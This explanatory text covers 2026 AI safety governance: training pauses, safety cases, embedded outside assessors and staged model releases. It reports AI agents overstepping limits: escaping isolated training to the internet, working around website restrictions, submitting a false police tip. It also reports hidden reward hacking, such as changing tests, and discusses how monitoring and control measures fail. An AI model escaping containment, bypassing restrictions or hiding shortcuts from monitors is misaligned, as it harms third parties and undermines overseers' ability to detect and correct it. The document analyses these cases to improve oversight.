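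On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Acting before it was certain was sensible, because the next training step might have brought Astra to the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

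Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The models that caused the damage were therefore below the Critical threshold, and the rule requiring safeguards during development did not apply to them. OpenAI defines Critical largely by attacks on well-protected targets, but a less capable model can harm a target with weaker defences, especially if hundreds of copies work together. The framework also covers models' capabilities more fully than the security of the developer's tests, which mattered at least as much in July.

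The framework leaves decisions to the company. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said the leaders in each risk area all reported to the head of safety. Outsiders have little way to tell whether the new arrangement gives those leaders more or less influence.

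### The August statement

OpenAI explained its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the document was published.

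OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Other training and test runs could use tools without the same supervision. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is weaker than Astra. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

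Uncertainty leads to a pause, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company under commercial pressure could save a lot of money by narrowing the coverage again, and outsiders might not notice.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason for the slowdown. He told a journalist quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. Better isolation can limit the harm from a misaligned model but does not correct its behaviour, so OpenAI also promised to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

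Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, criticised the announcement as "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. OpenAI did give up time and money, so the pause was more than publicity. But the company chose what to pause, for how long and what would count as enough improvement, and Neff's question applies to all three choices.

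### The second pause

OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 20, a research model in an isolated training environment reached the internet while trying to identify the author of a blog post. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs the response from OpenAI's incident report. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves, and did so about two and a half hours after the alert.

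OpenAI announced a new training pause on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause alongside the company's disclosure that agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. However, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gives the September internet access as the reason for the pause.

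OpenAI said publicly that it would resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards, a condition nobody else could test. The incident report was more specific. According to Zinner, OpenAI promised to verify that it had closed the gap, add independent layers of blocking and have testers look for other ways around the safeguards. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new run.

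Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after an 11-day pause. Reuters reports that OpenAI announced it on October 23. If the October 1 date is right, the public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models.

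| Work that OpenAI paused | Length of the pause | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From the July incident; some runs resumed earlier than others | Each workload had to meet new security controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
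| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| Training, tests and other runs with tools by the most capable models | About 11 days, to October 1 | Tighter security and no internet access during frontier training |

OpenAI never stopped all of its training. In August it continued smaller-scale runs, partly to check that the new safeguards worked. Collingridge would probably have approved of pauses that a company can impose and lift within weeks, because they make mistakes easier to correct. But such pauses are much easier to use when the company itself wants to stop.

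### Safety documents before a training run

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). The paper proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting.

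Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them for AI as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI proposes making this argument earlier, before the developer has finished the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

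卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in OpenAI's guidelines. The team responsible for a training run prepares the safety case. Someone else looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk separately and sets out both in a dissent report, to which the team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

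The leader of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run must pause automatically. If someone finds a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the causes, publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

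A person with a veto has more power than a member of a Chinese ethics committee, who can't block a project alone. The performance reviews give the guidelines some of the accountability that Japan's principles lack, because a named person has to explain a decision and may face consequences for it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines were still at an early stage when the company published them. The board's safety committee can see the documents and auditors should get enough access to check them, but the public gets the findings only after something has gone wrong.

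### A small safety case for Heron

Suppose the company behind Heron wants to spend four weeks teaching it to repair software through reinforcement learning. The main claim of its safety case is that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. Five supporting claims might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can't reach the internet from the training environment | Engineers inspect the environment, and a separate team spends two weeks looking for a way out | Any successful connection, or a new flaw in the software that isolates Heron |
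| Staff would soon know if Heron got out | The company stages 200 breaches, and monitoring catches 198 | A real connection that monitoring overlooked, or written reasoning that leaves out what Heron is doing |
| Someone would stop the run in time | In surprise drills by day and night, staff stop the run within five minutes | A drill in which the automatic stop fails or nobody knows who is in charge |
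| Heron seldom tries to cross boundaries | In tests that give it an easy chance to cheat, the latest checkpoint almost never does | Signs that Heron recognises the tests, or worse results from a later checkpoint |
| Heron could do only limited damage before the stop | Its test results are well below the company's Critical threshold | A sudden rise in ability during the run |

The supporting claims partly back one another up. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the isolation fails during the run, and a 1 in 20 chance that the monitoring or the stop then fails too. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is 1 in 2,000. If one mistake could cause both, such as an error in a setting that both systems use, the chance might be close to 1 in 100. Anyone writing a dissent report should look for such mistakes.

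According to the company's summary, which Zinner quotes, OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the training environment would keep the model offline and that monitoring would detect it if it got online anyway. The model did get online, which disproved the first assumption. Monitoring caught this run, but the logs contained other successful connections that it had underrated. Another detector might have helped, but OpenAI had configured it to exclude the run's environment.

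Zinner points out that the summary covers containing the model and detecting an escape, but not what staff should do next, which is the stage at which the response failed. The full document may cover this. In Heron's case, the night-time drill could have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work.

### Why full safety cases remain an aspiration

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because, it says, each new level of AI capability brings complexity that developers did not foresee, so a safety argument about a model can't yet be as rigorous as one about an aircraft or a reactor. This rigor is especially hard to achieve during training. An engineer can test an aircraft wing and expect the next wing of the same design to behave the same way, but training changes the model, so evidence from one checkpoint may be out of date within days.

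Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is more optimistic. In an interview that Zinner discusses, he described failures of containment as problems that a company can find and fix: "It's as simple as engineering." He said Nvidia devotes 10 to 20% of the company to design and 80% to verification, while AI laboratories do roughly the reverse. He is probably right that the laboratories should put more effort into verification. However, chip designers can compare a chip with a detailed specification, and nobody has a complete specification of how an agent should behave. In September, OpenAI's model reached the internet through behaviour that its training process already penalised.

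Treating the safety case as an aspiration also suits OpenAI, because without a pass mark it can describe almost any document as progress towards one and continue training. Even so, an incomplete case seems much better than none. Because OpenAI wrote down what it had assumed in September, outsiders could see which assumptions failed, which a general promise to take care would not have allowed.

### The November account

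OpenAI set out its safeguards again, this time by stage, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on November 18. During research, it isolates models. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. After release, it also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of customers.

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), at the research stage OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

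Thirty-five seconds is far quicker than the two and a half hours in September, but it is counted from when someone gives the instruction. In September, staff spent most of the time unsure whether to give it. The automatic stop addresses that uncertainty more directly, as long as it works this time and the monitoring detects the connection.

Offline training also has a drawback. Agents that will use the web have to practise on copies of websites or stored pages, which can't reproduce everything that happens online. An agent trained this way may first access the real internet when employees start using the agent, which makes the tests before internal deployment more important.

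### Two findings from October

When OpenAI paused its training in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had also submitted real forms.

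One of these forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The police marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic seems not to have known about the tip when it made its confident statement in August.

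Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution because it works even if nobody can predict what Claude will do. The suspension covers only evaluations, though, and some of the actions took place during internal use. The company will also find it harder to learn how Claude behaves on real websites, which it needs to know before release.

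Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers rely on this reasoning to supervise the models, and monitoring systems, including OpenAI's, check it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published on October 13, Google described a training run that used a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes instead of repairing the code. Google had accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

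Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone would have suggested that the training had worked. The penalty had made the written reasoning look better while making it less useful as a warning. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

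For Heron, Anthropic's experience would cast doubt on the claim that the model seldom crosses boundaries, and the best response would be to cut off its access. Google's error would undermine the claim that staff would notice a problem, and cutting off access wouldn't restore confidence in that claim. The company would have to show that it had never rewarded or punished Heron for the content of its reasoning, and test whether that reasoning matched Heron's actions. A promise not to penalize the reasoning isn't enough, because an accidental penalty is easy to miss.

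### A limit based on perplexity

A company that pauses alone can lose ground to competitors that keep training. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as people grew more confident in the safeguards and as human capabilities improved. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

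Such an agreement needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI's suggestion is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The tester gives the model part of a text, notes the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next, and repeats this through the whole text. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

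perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. If the laboratories set a threshold of 4, a company whose next model was likely to score 3.5 would first have to prove that it could monitor that model properly. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI specified neither the threshold nor the standard of proof.

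Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It is a single number that developers can calculate during training, and it tends to improve steadily as models grow, so a laboratory could see a limit approaching. OpenAI also published how its scores had changed over time, so competitors could compare theirs.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

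A company could game the score fairly easily. The score depends on which texts the tester chooses and how the model divides them into tokens, and a company could also train a model to predict slightly worse on the kind of text in the test. An independent tester with a secret collection of texts could prevent some of this.

The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. This training can make a model much better at using tools and completing long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore continue to build more capable agents, using the kind of training that OpenAI had paused twice in three months.

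## Outside assessors inside an AI company: OpenAI's 2026 pilot

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which staff from four outside organisations examine its models and safety tests as embedded assessors, independent evaluators who work inside a developer with access to non-public models and records. Until then, OpenAI had largely judged for itself whether it met its own conditions for training. The assessors can publish criticism and appeal to a committee of OpenAI's board, but the terms they have described do not let them stop a training run. By early December, one of the four organisations was publicly complaining about its access.

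### Why outsiders may doubt a company's own tests

Suppose the company behind Heron reports that the model tried to evade monitoring in only 2 of 10,000 tests. The figure may be accurate, but it could mislead people even if nobody lied. The company chose the tests and may have left out the kind of task on which Heron misbehaves. It also holds the records, so nobody else can check how it classified doubtful cases. And it earns money from Heron only after release, which gives its staff a reason to accept a good result quickly and re-examine a bad one.

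Outside testing before release solves part of this problem. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks.

External evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough: some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident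 because the problem arose much earlier.

### Six days in August

The precedent for the pilot was METR's investigation of that incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They studied what the agents had done and how they had reasoned between June 26 and July 13.

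Because OpenAI could redact the report, Wijk and colleagues stated at the top that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. This is useful because readers can't judge for themselves whether the deleted passages mattered.

Six days is very little time to investigate an incident. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the incident's causes in training, could take weeks or months. The investigators also arrived after the damage was done, whereas assessors in the pilot examine models during training and internal use, when OpenAI can still change them.

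### What the four assessors examine

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
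| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it is to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims suit an outside assessor because one good counterexample can refute any of them. They could form part of a safety case. OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its own assessments.

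Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a service for OpenAI's engineers gives the public little reason to trust OpenAI.

Mowshowitz considers all four good choices and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But on September 12, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and the pilot falls short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable.

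### The rules and their gaps

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a protocol for the pilot, and the assessors have published some of their own terms. Most of the rules help protect the assessors' independence, though each leaves OpenAI some control.

**Scope.** A company could invite assessors in and then steer them towards its best work. Agreeing on the scope in advance makes this harder, as does METR's freedom to choose what to investigate within its assigned run. Transluce can ask for more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

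Two sides can agree on a scope and still interpret it differently. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks.

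The word "initial" may explain some of the disagreement, since OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages. But Apollo can hardly judge from part of one training run whether models have misbehaved during internal use. Nightingale, an AI safety research group, concluded that the access was not enough to assess Apollo's four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

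An outsider who receives only selected extracts can't tell what is missing. Transluce's staff work on site, where they can use a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety-case documents, and they can run some of their own tests. But OpenAI supplies the devices and must approve each team member. It needs to screen people for security, but it could also use this power to keep out a harsh critic.

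**Talking to employees.** Documents often omit what everyone in the office knows, such as which alerts staff routinely ignore. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four groups were really allowed to talk to them. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward. Assessors also can't read Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

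An **attestation** is a formal statement from OpenAI confirming something an assessor learned from an employee. It protects both sides against misunderstandings and prevents the company from later dismissing a confirmed fact as one person's opinion. But Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers won't learn what the employee said.

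**Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.** An assessor who depends on OpenAI's money or hopes to work there soon might soften a finding. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, and a cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an assessor and OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Other ties are harder to avoid. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

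None of this removes an assessor's wish to be invited back. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI would have to grant broader access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges similar pressures in an earlier pilot. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is understandable, but a company's critics might have chosen differently.

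**Disputes.** OpenAI's staff could quietly block a difficult inquiry if they had the last word on access and redactions. Transluce can take a disagreement from its contact at OpenAI to the executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee is still part of OpenAI, and an appeal could use up much of a six-week assessment.

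Without a right to publish, an assessor could end up lending credibility to a company while keeping its criticism private. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, though it can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

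In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, and a short one would protect people who might otherwise be attacked.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI never releases, even though the pilot's main attraction is that it lets outsiders examine models before release. The committee will still get the complete report.

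### Testing by a public body

Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute can also test models, without depending on a developer for future work. To learn how dangerous Heron would be if a hacker used it, such a body could build a simulated company network and see whether Heron can break in.

Officials design the network and judge the result, so their report is stronger evidence about Heron's abilities than another test by the company would be. But if nobody is defending the network, a successful break-in doesn't show that Heron could defeat an alert security team.

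Such a test can show what Heron is able to do, but not whether Heron misbehaved in training or whether the company's staff responded properly to alerts. Embedded assessors ask those last two questions, and they need the records to answer them.

A public body needs skilled staff too. According to Faisal, OpenAI says the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. If so, that is as much a reason to build that ability in government as to rely on assessors the company invites. Even a capable agency would need legal power, since companies can decline to take part in the US testing scheme.

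### The proposed industry standards body

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed another arrangement, a US-led standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Elon Musk suggested a looser version, in which American and Chinese companies would test one another's models.

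FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the industry. It can do this largely because US law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. An AI body with the same structure but without such a law would be much weaker, because a company that disliked a result could leave.

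A common body would have some advantages over separate pilots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, so each assessor must negotiate its own terms with a company that can choose someone else. Shared rules would make it harder for a company to favour a lenient assessor. They would also let outsiders compare companies, which METR avoided doing.

However, the largest companies might write standards that they already meet. Testing before deployment would also come too late for the problems Apollo wants to find during training. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to the relevant outsiders, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what testers find.

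The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. This would stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient, but the evaluators' findings would not necessarily have any consequences.

### If the company disagrees

Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a form of deception in an internal-only model, but OpenAI thinks Transluce's own test produced the behaviour and wants to keep using the model to write code. Transluce could first take its evidence to the executives and, if they weren't persuaded, to the Safety and Security Committee.

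The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring. OpenAI has also said that the committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. A well-founded warning could therefore hold back the model if the committee accepted it.

Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The restructuring agreements require the company to consider only its mission in safety decisions, but directors who share responsibility for its finances may find that hard.

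If the committee sided with OpenAI, Transluce could not publish the result, because it concerns an internal-only model. Transluce could still say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, and people might guess that something was wrong. Apollo could publish a disputed finding more freely, subject to redactions, but its reports might appear after OpenAI had finished training the model.

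For now, publicity is probably the assessors' best source of leverage. According to Faisal, OpenAI uses outside assessment as an argument against government-led oversight, so a respected assessor leaving in protest would embarrass the company. A senior executive replied quickly to Meinke's complaint, but as of December 5 it had not led OpenAI to announce wider access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI could give these findings more influence without waiting for Congress. Its September guidelines already require a dissent report on each safety case. The company could let an embedded assessor write that report, and could send any unresolved objection to the committee before training continued.

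## Release in stages: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Embedded assessors examine a model before the public can use it, though the company's own staff may already be using it. Release is a series of decisions to give access to staff, outside testers, vetted partners and finally everyone else. A company that spreads these decisions over several months can learn from each group before admitting the next. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that would no longer cause concern. Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

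### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and held back the largest. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that the company also withheld the code and training data.

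In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The gaps gave it time to look for misuse. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but might change that plan because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version. It also published a standard legal agreement to help other organisations share models with partners.

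The wait produced some useful evidence. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported in November, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's writing at 6.91 out of 10 and the August version's at 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed unlikely to add much danger. Other partners had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detection software caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

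Some AI researchers called the original decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. The lack of misuse doesn't settle the argument, because a harmless model and a successful precaution would have led to the same result. By November other developers had released larger language models, so OpenAI could no longer keep the ability from anyone. It finished the staged release partly to give the field a complete example of one.

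The staged release of GPT-2 was a fairly informative experiment that took little effort. But OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so although it could withhold the next model, it couldn't recall the ones it had already released.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Seven years after OpenAI worried about what GPT-2 might do, Anthropic could list things its own model had already done. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), nearly all of them without human guidance.

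One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine.

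On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because it first needed better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Outside testers, including government bodies, had examined the model.

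The partners could use Mythos Preview for defensive security work, such as scanning their own code, and agreed to share what they learned where possible. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

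Anthropic states in the model's system card that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. The company deserves credit for withholding it anyway, but it could also have reversed that decision without breaking its own rules.

Progress on repairs has been slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. A flaw remains dangerous until it is patched, so the head start is useful only if maintainers have the time and staff to make the repairs.

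### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released a public version on June 9, less than three months after it had judged all existing safeguards insufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It released the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was reserved for selected partners. Fable's system could pass risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to van Weelie's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

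The company kept this arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, whereas organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff, to an early version of Mythos Preview | A 24-hour internal review beforehand |
| April 7 | About 50 partner organisations | Defensive security work |
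| June 2 | About 150 more organisations | They had to meet Anthropic's requirements |
| June 9 | The public, to Fable 5; selected partners, to Mythos 5 | Strict safeguards on Fable |
| October 6 | Security professionals, through three levels of access | Anthropic checks that applicants qualify |
| November 9 | The public, to Fable 5.2; approved organisations, to Mythos 5.2 | Strict safeguards on Fable |

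Some of the dates are when Anthropic made announcements. Several partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before April 7, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the second group before all its members had met the requirements.

The split has a clear advantage over OpenAI's approach in 2019. OpenAI gave everyone a smaller model, whereas Anthropic can restrict only the model's ability to attack a network. Most people who want an AI system to write a report or repair a program don't need that ability. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can also tighten the safeguards later or withdraw access altogether, as it did for 18 days after the US government's order in June.

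However, a criminal may find wording that gets past the safeguards, and they may also refuse a scientist with a legitimate question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an earlier change to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, so the first version had evidently blocked a lot of harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company said on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved.

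### Protection and the power of the gatekeeper

The case for giving defenders a head start is strong when the danger is as specific as it was in April. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, criminals could have used it to search for flaws on the same day as the people responsible for fixing them. Partners' repairs also protect outsiders. A small hospital that runs Linux benefits when the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, as long as the hospital installs the update.

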